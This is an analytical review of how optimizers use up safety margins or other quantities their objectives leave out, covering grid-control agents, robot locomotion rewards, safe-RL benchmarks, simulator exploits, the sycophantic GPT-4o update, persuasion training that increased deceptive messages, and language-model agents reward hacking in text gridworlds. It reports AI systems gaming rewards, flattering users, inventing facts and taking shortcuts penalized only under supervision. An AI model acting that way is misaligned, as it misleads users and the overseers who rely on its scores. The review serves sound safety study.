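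The agents also failed to gain much of the available margin, even though the score included it. Marot and colleagues used full knowledge of each scenario to calculate a near-best plan, then set a scale on which that plan scored 100 and doing nothing scored 0. The drifting agent scored between 47 and 93. Most agents rarely acted once they had dealt with overloads, whereas the near-best plan changed something every two or three steps. Teams had concentrated on survival because a single cascade could lose them the prize.

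One of the successful teams trained on its own reward, which strongly penalized overloads, instead of the official score. The official formula gives zero both to a line loaded at 101% and to one at 150%, so it gives a learning algorithm no guidance on how to reduce an overload.

### An opponent that cuts lines

The 2020 competition moved closer to the problem of N-1 security. In one of its two tracks, an automatic opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The scoring also changed (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*). An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a controller that did nothing, and 80 for completing the week. The last 20 points were for reducing the cost of energy losses.

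The winning team, from the Chinese company Baidu, trained its agent with a reward based only on how long it survived. This reward has no term for margins, but an agent that leaves its lines nearly full will not last long against an opponent that cuts the busiest ones. The reward therefore depends on margins indirectly, through the environment.

Marot and colleagues report that agents trained against an opponent became more robust and eventually performed better. The winner still averaged only 59 points on this track. Of the 24 weekly scenarios, there were nine that no agent completed, almost all of them in winter, when demand is high and the lines are closer to capacity.

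No agent won any points for reducing energy losses. We can therefore learn little from the competition about whether a strong optimizer would have sacrificed security for lower costs, because no agent reduced costs enough to face that choice.

An opponent also tests only a sample of contingencies, whereas an operator would check them all. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) built the operator's rule into the controller. Their N-1 strategy looks for topology changes that would keep the grid stable even if a line were missing. It also raised the competition score, because the test included line losses.

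### RL2Grid

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, built a larger benchmark on the same simulation software, with advice from grid operators. An episode lasts a month. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of three parts:

R = αS + βL + ηC.

S is a bonus for keeping the grid running. L is the total spare capacity on all the lines, with an overloaded line counted as negative. C is a penalty for energy losses and for the cost of changing generator output.

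Successful agents tended to keep wide line margins. L rises with those margins, so the reward should produce this behavior. The result counts against the idea that learned controllers generally run grids close to their limits, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that optimization uses up margins the objective leaves out.

These agents were also fairly weak optimizers. On the smallest grid, the best standard algorithm kept the power on for 74% of the month. Adding a rule to do nothing while every line was below 95% loading raised that to 99%. On the three larger grids that Marchesini and colleagues tested, no agent lasted more than 29% of the month.

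The benchmark provides some evidence that returning a grid to its original topology helps on larger grids. A second rule worked like the first, but also restored the original topology step by step while all lines were below 95%. On the smallest grid, agents with this rule did worse than agents that simply waited. On the larger grids they did better with all three algorithms, and the advantage was greatest on the two grids where an opponent disconnected lines. This would make sense if the original topology provides some reserve against the loss of lines. The differences are modest, though, and the grids vary in other ways.

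Marchesini and colleagues also tried to impose safety as a constraint. They used a Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty for each violation, raises the penalty while violations continue and lowers it once they stop. One version penalized unmet demand and the splitting of the grid into islands, and the other penalized overloads and the disconnections they cause.

The agents in both versions struggled to keep the grid running and overloaded lines even more severely than the agents without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the agents had trouble learning anything useful under the penalties. They tested only one constrained method, on the smallest grid, so the results are weak evidence about constraints in general.

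Even an agent that satisfied the second constraint might not have kept much margin, because a line counts as safe at any loading up to 100%. A grid with every line at 99% would meet the constraint. The benchmark also does not enforce N-1 security. Marchesini and colleagues list it as a need for future versions, and recommend that simulators test every contingency or use an opponent designed for the particular controller.

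### Margins before and after an outage

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, measured the safety margin directly, as 1 minus the loading of the busiest line. The margin is negative when a line is overloaded. The reward penalized overloads and collapse, but Malik does not describe any reward for staying well below the limits.

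The study compares several designs. A "flat" agent is a single learned policy that acts on the grid directly. A shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks any that would overload a line. In a hierarchical agent, the learned policy picks from a short list of high-level actions and a separate layer carries out its choice.

The table gives the tightest margin in each episode, averaged over episodes. The first two columns of figures are for a small grid, and the last is for a large grid that the agents had not trained on.

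| Agent | Small grid, normal operation | Small grid, forced line outage | Large grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.12 |
| Flat with shield | 0.11 | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| Random safe actions | 0.04 | not given | not given |
| Hierarchical | not given | not given | 0.02 |
| Hierarchical with shield | not given | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Malik writes that the study reports worst-case margins across episodes too, but the tables contain only averages.

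The flat agent looks acceptable in normal operation, where it lasted 164 of 200 steps on average, with its busiest line peaking at 92% of the limit. After a forced outage, it lasted only 50 steps and overloaded its lines by 21%. The loadings in the invented city also look fine until a line fails.

The shield helped the flat agent last longer, 158 steps on average, but didn't keep the grid's lines within their limits. A shield of this kind can block an action that would overload a line. When the outage itself causes the overload, there may be no action to block, and the shield's fallback is to do nothing. It also checks only the next step on the grid as it stands, so it would approve an action that left the grid one failure away from collapse.

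On the large grid, the flat agent did about as well as the full system, with a margin of 0.12 against 0.13, and all the agents survived to the end. Malik did not force outages there, so those results don't show which agent was better prepared for one.

None of this proves that the reward caused the thin margins. Malik did not train the same agent with a reward for margin, the natural comparison. Other reasons for caution are that the text still contains a drafting note about replacing the figures, and that it gives the shield's usual threshold as 100% loading in one place and 98% in another.

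### Language models as grid planners

A language-model agent gets its objective from written instructions, so an omission can be as simple as a missing phrase. Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) on a synthetic 200-node grid modelled on part of Illinois. Each could change the grid, run a simulation, read the results and try again, up to 20 times.

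The agents' instructions for one task, an N-1 study, were to test the loss of single lines and identify the most critical ones, "ranked by cost increase, voltage violation, or infeasibility". An outage is infeasible if the remaining grid can't be run within all its limits, which often means a blackout is possible.

All four agents picked the same line as the most costly to lose. It connects a nuclear plant, and losing it raises costs by 21.6%. They did worse on infeasible outages. Three found one such outage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found none, and all four missed a second.

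Konjicija and Peleš conclude that the agents put cost before feasibility simply because the instructions listed cost first. They note that a power engineer would consider a potential blackout more serious than a cost increase, whatever the order of the words. They do not report testing the reverse order, so their explanation is plausible but has no direct support. They also suspect that the agents missed the second outage because they did not search far enough down the list of heavily loaded lines. The instructions did include feasibility, so the problem is that the agents gave it too low a priority, not that it was left out.

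Another of their tasks is closer to a case of an omitted safety margin. The agents had to reduce generation cost "by adjusting generator dispatch while maintaining feasibility". The task was deliberately impossible, because the generators were already sharing the load at the lowest possible cost, $27,564. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tried to lower the cost and reported that they could not.

GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed which generators were running and cut the cost by 36.9% and 34.9% respectively. Konjicija and Peleš explain that such large savings were possible because the test grid had a large spinning reserve. The instructions covered cost and feasibility but not reserve, and a grid can be feasible with very little reserve as long as nothing breaks.

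This looks like a small example of the pattern, but the study does not report how much reserve remained or whether the cheaper grid would survive the loss of a line. The original reserve may have been far larger than necessary. Konjicija and Peleš treat the result as a misunderstanding of the term "dispatch" and propose giving the agents clearer definitions. That would stop this shortcut, but an agent whose instructions never mention the reserve could still reduce it in other ways. The other two models had the same instructions and left the reserve alone, so the omission did not make this outcome inevitable.

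### Four agents and one reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a reserve that several agents share. Four copies of one language model act as members of an energy community, each with surplus electricity by day and unmet demand at night. Each agent can store its surplus, contribute it to the shared reserve, reduce its own demand or draw on the reserve. The utility grid supplies any remaining demand.

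The reserve refills according to the same law that ecologists use for fish stocks. If it holds S kilowatt-hours (kWh) and its capacity is K, each round adds

rS(1 − S/K),

where r sets the speed of renewal. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, and an empty reserve does not refill at all unless agents contribute to it. At the start K is 60 kWh and S is 30.

After using their own stored surplus, the four agents together need 11 kWh from the reserve each round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied r so that the fastest possible renewal was above, equal to or below this amount. They then measured the reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve fell short of half full. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round less than half full, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

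| Model | Renewal up to 13.75 kWh | Up to 11 kWh | Up to 10 kWh | Up to 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The agents drained the reserve when renewal could not cover their needs, but not when it could. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs had at least one round, out of 24, that ended with the reserve effectively empty. At least 93% of the energy that agents had to take from the utility grid was taken in the second half of the run.

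In the scarcest condition, demand exceeded peak renewal by only 1.83 kWh a round, or about 0.46 kWh for each agent, out of a nightly demand of 10 kWh. The agents could have kept the reserve going by drawing modestly less early on. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues confirmed this by calculating a policy that served the whole group well over the long run. Under that policy, the reserve never fell below half full.

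In the scarcest condition, greater reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no clear difference for the other two models.

The reserve is less clearly an omitted quantity. Each agent was instructed to maintain its own electricity service for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group. The agents were not told to preserve the reserve, but the goal of maintaining service in later rounds gave them a reason to do so. The case resembles the tree-chopping agent of Shah and colleagues, whose objective also depended on the resource through its future reward.

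Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four self-interested optimizers would preserve the reserve if each valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the language models did. The language models therefore behaved as if they were impatient, though poor planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behavior. The researchers also stress that their grid model is an abstraction and not a simulator of power flows, so it is better evidence about shared resources than about grids.

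### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its briefing on the panel's findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes a cascade driven by high voltage. As the voltage rose, generators in Spain disconnected and stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more generators. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the loss of generation at more than 2.5 gigawatts in about 78 seconds. Automatic defence plans worked as designed, but they mainly addressed shortages of generation, which lower the grid's frequency, and could not stop this kind of cascade.

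The blackout fits the pattern only in part. Margins were missing, according to Power Magazine: Spanish rules let the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network reach 435 kilovolts, while some generators had to stay connected only up to that same level, and the panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive-power margins could have prevented the cascade. Incentives were also weak, since ENTSO-E found that conventional generators faced no economic consequence for missing their reactive-power targets, and pv magazine reports that operators could not see in real time how far supply fell short of what the grid required. Reactive power was therefore required but weakly enforced. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the final report, attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including earlier oscillations and uneven voltage control. The blackout is good evidence that a grid can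 run short of a margin that nobody has a strong incentive to provide, but none of these accounts names an AI controller as a cause or shows anyone using up the margin to get a better score.

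## What do simulated robots do when the reward leaves out physical limits?

A robot designer usually has to write physical limits into the reward one at a time, with separate penalties for faults such as hard landings, jerky movement and dragging a foot, whereas a grid operator can look up most of the limits that matter. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), rewards for humanoid robots often have 20 or more terms. Designers do most of the training in simulation because learning to walk by trial and error takes a huge number of falls.

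The reward can therefore leave out problems that would affect a real machine, such as motor strain, impact, wear or a fall. The simulated world can also leave out a law of physics or a rule of the task, so the robot can learn behaviour that is impossible for a real machine or useless to its owners.

### A fast gait and a cooler one

Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot can run in two ways. Gait A reaches 2.0 metres per second (m/s) with a mean squared torque of 400, in arbitrary units, and gait B reaches 1.6 m/s with a mean squared torque of 100. Torque is the turning force that a motor applies to a joint, and the heat in an electric motor grows roughly with the square of its torque. Gait A therefore produces about four times as much heat as gait B for 25% more speed.

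A reward for speed alone picks gait A. A designer who wants to spare the motors can subtract a penalty with some weight w:

reward = speed − w × mean squared torque.

Gait B then scores higher if

1.6 − 100w > 2.0 − 400w,

which means that w must be more than 0.4/300, or about 0.0013.

The weight can also be so large that standing still scores higher than moving. If standing takes a mean squared torque of 20, it scores higher than gait B once w is above 0.02.

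| Behaviour | w = 0 | w = 0.001 | w = 0.005 | w = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait A | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| Gait B | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −1.4 |
| Standing still | 0.0 | −0.02 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

When the torque penalty has a weight of 0.001, the robot runs exactly as it would without the penalty. Someone who checked only whether the reward included a torque term would miss this.

The formula also doesn't include the motors' limit. If the motors overheat at a mean squared torque above 90, gait B damages them too, and if they can bear 500, the penalty reduces speed unnecessarily. A constraint would use the limit directly. For example, "run as fast as possible with a mean squared torque of at most 150" picks gait B without needing a penalty weight.

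*ECO* (2026) takes this approach to energy use in humanoid walking. It argues that designers keep energy penalties mild to avoid disrupting the main goal, so the penalties often do little to reduce excess torque. It also objects that the weights have no clear physical meaning. A reward table in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) illustrates this, with a weight of 1.5 for matching the commanded speed and 0.00001 for torque. Torque readings can be large numbers, so nobody can tell from the weight alone whether 0.00001 is too small.

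### Rewards written by a language model

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared rewards that a language model wrote with and without safety instructions. They built on Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes several candidate rewards as code. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate in simulation, and a separate task score ranks the policies. The language model then uses the results to write better candidates.

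Eureka optimizes the reward function as well as the policy. Ma and colleagues point out that a robot can often get a higher score in simulation by over-exerting its motors. A candidate reward with a torque penalty would discourage this and rank below one without it, so the search tends to select rewards that leave safety out. Even if the language model included the penalty, the ranking could remove it.

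The main test used the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The plain prompt asked for a reward that would make the robot run forward at exactly 2.0 m/s. The safety prompt added that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with smooth leg movements, a level torso at a set height and joints kept away from their limits.

The reward that GPT-4 wrote from the longer prompt multiplies five numbers, for speed, torso height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. The joint-limit number is 0 if any joint is outside its range and 1 otherwise, so a violation makes the whole reward zero at that instant, however well the robot is running. With an ordinary subtracted penalty, enough extra speed could make up for the violation. The reward has no term for torque, though smoother movements may well reduce torque.

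The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot on a 5-metre track. They had trained some of the policies with domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics (such as friction, mass and motor strength) so that the policy does not depend on exact values.

| Reward | Domain randomization | Average speed (m/s) | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no safety instructions | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
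| Language model, safety instructions | No | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Language model, safety instructions | Yes | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Human designers | Yes | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The largest contrast, 0.0 against 1.66, is between policies that differ in both reward and domain randomization. The first two rows are a fairer test of the reward because neither policy had domain randomization. Even there, one robot fails to walk while the other usually covers most of the track.

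This is good evidence that the safety instructions helped, but weaker evidence about motor strain in particular. The instructions changed several things at once, including posture, and the comparison does not show which change got the robot moving. The test was also too short for heat or wear to matter much. At 1.83 m/s, the average speed for the best configuration, a robot covers 5 metres in under three seconds.

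### Terms that protect the hardware

*Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of leaving out a reward term. The humanoid's full reward included one term for foot height and another for avoiding stumbles. With both terms, a step took about a quarter of a second and the robot put its foot down gently. Without either one, the robot moved faster, and the contact forces spiked high enough to risk damaging the hardware.

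Neither term measures force, but both protect the robot indirectly by shaping how its feet move. Without them, the policy moved faster but landed harder. The comparison covers one robot and a few versions of its reward, so it shows that this trade-off can happen, but not how common it is.

Other designers penalize impact itself. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) gives the formula for a penalty on the force F, in newtons, when a foot lands:

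penalty = max(0, F − 1,100)².

(The reward then multiplies this by a weight.) A landing at 1,200 newtons gives a penalty of 10,000 and one at 1,300 gives 40,000, but a landing at 1,099 newtons gives none. As with the power lines that counted as safe at any loading up to 100%, this term gives the policy no incentive to stay well below the threshold. Whether any margin remains depends on how far below the breaking point the designers set the threshold.

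The list of penalties can be long. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) uses a humanoid reward that penalizes energy use, rapid changes of action, joint acceleration, vertical bouncing, sliding feet, force on the feet and contact between the ground and other parts of the body, among other things.

A reward can account for energy use but measure it badly. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) explains that a penalty on absolute power treats pushing and braking by the leg motors alike, although a humanoid needs braking to steady its torso. The method therefore penalizes only the work that adds energy. Penalizing both might save energy but make the robot less stable. The method also penalizes having both feet off the ground, because early in training the policy may hop repeatedly instead of walking.

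A long list of reward terms isn't always necessary. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* trained policies for two models of humanoid robot with a compact set of terms, including ones for matching the commanded velocity and avoiding extreme joint positions. It also varied the physics and pushed the simulated robots during training. The policies worked on real robots. Pushes that can come at any moment favor policies that keep some balance in reserve, even if no reward term mentions it. Similarly, Baidu's grid controller benefited from keeping spare capacity on its lines because an opponent kept cutting them. But pushes don't discourage overheating or gear wear unless the simulator models those too.

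### Agents that ignore a cost

Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning deliberately leave safety limits out of the reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used benchmark, records a "cost" separately from the reward and compares it with a limit. An ordinary learning algorithm uses only the reward, so the benchmark measures the cost even though the algorithm does not try to reduce it.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster successor with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost, met this limit in only 3 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty.

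The table compares it with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the kind of adjustable penalty that Marchesini and colleagues tried on a power grid. All four rows are for the easiest level.

| Task | PPO reward | PPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 5,376 | 1,153 | 2,443 | 12 |
| Small robot visiting goals among hazards | 36.6 | 100.4 | 34.3 | 24.9 |
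| Humanoid under a low ceiling | 5,230 | 20.2 | 2,793 | 6.4 |
| Two-legged walker on a path with hazards | 8,262 | 15.0 | 8,974 | 16.6 |

Breaking the speed limit more than doubled the humanoid's reward, but the robot among hazards gained very little from its violations. On that task, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost by three quarters and lost only 6% of the reward. In one recorded episode, PPO cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while an agent trained to respect the limit went around most of the hazards and reached 31. PPO still took the shortcuts, just as a system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model uses up an omitted attribute however small the gain.

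In the last two tasks, PPO stayed within the limit even though it ignored costs. The humanoid's usual way of moving happened to keep its centre of mass below the ceiling task's limit of 1.30 metres. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered this limit to 1.15 metres, PPO's cost rose to 52.1. SAC, another algorithm that ignored costs, exceeded the allowed cost even at 1.30 metres. A designer who had tested only PPO at 1.30 metres might have concluded that the robot was safe under low ceilings.

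These results are weak evidence of how often an omission does harm in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks so that a high reward usually comes with a high cost. Many of the costs also count broken rules rather than damage, since the robot can pass through some of the hazards unhurt and the humanoid does not break at its speed limit.

The benchmark is more informative about repairs. The simplest repair, subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed rate, kept agents within the limit in 12 of the 24 combinations. PPO-Lagrangian did so in 23, a much better record than the similar method had on Marchesini and colleagues' small grid, but it often earned much less reward. Under the higher ceiling it lost almost half, even though PPO, which ignores the cost, had already met the limit. In the hardest version of another task, a six-legged robot had to walk with four of its feet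 off the ground. PPO-Lagrangian kept the cost at 1.4 but earned a reward of zero.

### When the simulated world leaves something out

A simulated humanoid usually has to stay upright because of a rule that substitutes for a missing term in its reward. In many walking tasks, the attempt ends when the robot's torso drops below a set height. In Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, the standard humanoid must keep its torso between 1 and 2 metres above the ground. The rule saves computing time and makes learning easier, because the algorithm doesn't have to learn from a robot thrashing on the floor.

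One team removed the rule to see what would happen, and described the experiment in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. The team wanted to find as many different gaits as possible, and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly touched the ground, which had seemed impossible for a walking robot. An earlier search had found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which flipped upside down and moved quickly without using its feet.

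The team was looking for unusual gaits, so they could count the result as a discovery. For someone who wanted a walking robot, it would be a failure that they could not detect from the reward for forward movement. The gait may not depend on unrealistic physics, since a real humanoid could perhaps also push itself along on its hips, though this would damage its casing somewhat.

Other tricks depend on physics that no real machine could use. Dharna and colleagues also describe agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, walls and ramps. The playground originally had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for going outside them. The seekers later learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents push themselves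 along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall.

In these cases the reward was right, since the hiders were supposed to stay hidden and the seekers were supposed to find them. Adding a term for an omitted quantity would not have been an obvious repair, so the researchers had to fix the simulated environment instead.

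Krakovna and colleagues argue that the deeper problem behind exploited simulator bugs is a false assumption that the designer never thought to state, which can also happen outside simulators. In their example, the designers of a system that manages real traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a capable enough system could find one.

### A flipped brick, a false grasp and stalled cars

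Some well-known robot failures come from rewards that leave out part of the task rather than a physical limit. The arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it had a reward that left out most of what stacking means. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. The arm failed at the task, but it did not wear itself out or use up any margin.

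The simulated claw that only seemed to grasp an object shows a fault in the human evaluation. The evaluators saw the scene from only one angle, so the researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, without changing the goal.

*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes simulated road users built for testing self-driving cars. The model learns from recorded traffic, and a tester can steer it towards higher scores for safety, map compliance, speed or acceleration. Each score is a sum of penalties. The "speed" score is misleadingly named because it penalizes movement, so a vehicle scores higher as it slows down and gets the best possible score if it never moves.

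When the researchers steered an early version of the model towards this score, the score rose by 51.3, against 8.15 for the main version. The early version looked six times as controllable. But it had brought 76% of road users almost to a halt, compared with 65% in the main version, and its average speed was only 61% of that in the recorded traffic. The main version kept 95%. ("Almost to a halt" means less than 0.1 metres per time step, or about 1 m/s.)

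Steering added only about 2 percentage points to the stalling in the main version, so most of it had other causes. The early version had a fifth as much training and lacked several later changes, so comparing the two versions doesn't show why the early one stalled so many vehicles. Steering the main version five times as hard slowed it further, to 89% of recorded speed, while the gain in the score rose to 14.1.

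The score leaves out progress along the road, which is part of what makes traffic realistic. This could make the tests misleading, though it doesn't reduce any vehicle's physical margin. A self-driving car that copes well with a street full of stalled vehicles may not cope with moving ones.

### Moving the policy to a real machine

The two kinds of gap lead to different failures on hardware. A trick that depends on impossible physics usually fails as soon as someone tries it on a real robot. For example, no real robot can surf on a box by pushing against nothing.

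Gait A would work on a real robot, at least for a while. If the simulator doesn't model temperature, a motor can apply high torque for a million simulated steps without overheating, so the policy doesn't learn to rest it. On the real robot, a protective circuit may cut the power mid-stride, making the robot fall. If nothing cuts the power, the robot keeps running at full speed while its motors and gears wear out. The engineer might then see excellent results for weeks before a gearbox breaks.

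Simulators can also have less dramatic errors than letting ramps through walls, and optimization tends to find them. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller that learned to play Doom inside a neural network trained to imitate the game. It found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting and made fireballs vanish as they formed. The real game has no such trick, and the controller's creators explained that a policy of this kind will usually fail there because it visits states where the learned model is wrong.

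One response is to withhold extra reward for behavior that the simulator models unreliably. Ma and colleagues also trained a robotic hand to rotate a cube, and their simulator sometimes gave extreme readings for the cube's rotation. They capped the task score at 0.25 radians per second, so an unrealistically fast spin earned no extra points.

Domain randomization is a broader response. It varies physical properties such as friction from one attempt to the next, so a trick that depends on one exact value stops working and the policy has to find something more robust. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* uses a related method that disturbs the joint torques during training.

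Ma and colleagues found that a policy can sometimes work on a real robot even when the simulator gets important physics wrong. They trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, which their simulator treated as rigid although the real one was soft and bouncy. Trained with varied physics and a reward that discouraged jerky movements, the robot stayed on the real ball for about 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, where a loose strap helped support it, compared with about 11 seconds in deliberately difficult simulations. Outdoors, it once stayed on for more than four minutes.

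But randomizing the simulated physics can also reduce a safety margin. In two of the running experiments, the language model had to choose how much to vary the physics without good information about which values were workable. In each experiment, 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved dangerously on the real robot, and many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the motors. All of these policies had trained on the reward with the safety terms, so the fault that strained the motors was in the simulation.

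A milder version of this is harder to notice. When the researchers used the full range of workable values for every physical parameter, including a very wide range of friction, the policies averaged 1.43 m/s on the real track, faster than the human-designed policy and not far behind the main method's 1.66 m/s. But readings from the robot's hips showed that these policies were applying excessive force, which could not be detected from their speed.

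## Do language-model agents and AI products show the same pattern?

Unlike a robot that lands too hard and eventually breaks, a chatbot that flatters people can keep looking successful as long as its makers count satisfied users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

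### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how an extra signal can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the flattering reply earns more when

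0.7 + 0.9w > 1.0 + 0.5w,

which means that w is above 0.75. The main signal penalizes flattery just as much as before, but it no longer decides which reply wins. In training, then, the fault was probably one of weight.

None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's written principles for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. The standard evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. A trial with a small number of users also went well, judged by their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the model. But the trial was particularly unlikely to catch sycophancy, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the new reward signal used.

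Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The company measured user approval but not sycophancy, and it published no figures for the change in either. Its account of the cause was also an early assessment, so the case is better evidence of how a harmful update can pass a release process than of how much flattery raised user approval.

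### Messages that win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured both the gain and the loss in such a trade-off. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

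The audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions or news articles they were based on, so a model could win votes with an invented detail without penalty. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version minus 50%, in percentage points. Another language model counted the misleading messages.

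| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One of the trained model's sales pitches described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. Both models also produced more populist rhetoric and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in sales was not just an artefact of the simulation.

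The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The largest figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, comes from the same method as the gain it is paired with, but it amounts to about three more misleading posts in every hundred.

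Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so leaving truth out of the score did not always reduce accuracy. Qwen's sales pitches also fit the theory poorly, because misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% under the simpler training method (about five more misleading pitches per thousand) while the win rate barely changed.

### Gridworlds in text

Outsiders do not know the reward used to train commercial models, so it is hard for them to tell what training added. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, avoided this problem by adapting the AI Safety Gridworlds, the small test environments that include the box puzzle. A language model receives the grid as text and chooses a move. The environment gives the agent a visible reward and keeps a hidden score that also reflects safety or the real purpose of the task. The prompt describes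 the grid and the available moves, but not the goal or the penalties.

They first tested four existing models without training them. The table gives average scores for two of the four.

| Task | GPT-5-mini, visible | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, visible | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a shortcut that is punished only under supervision | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
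| Water tomatoes, or make them all look watered | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Push a box without trapping it | 41.2 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| Complete laps of a boat race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

The box puzzle comes closest to a safety margin, because a move that traps the box can't be undone. If the text version keeps the original maximum penalty of 10 points, GPT-5-mini's gap of 6.4 means it trapped the box in at least 64% of episodes.

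The boat race is a less convincing case of gaming. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile to collect its reward, without going round the course. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned more visible reward, so GPT-5-mini was also playing badly by the visible score. A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a task about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and walked into it.

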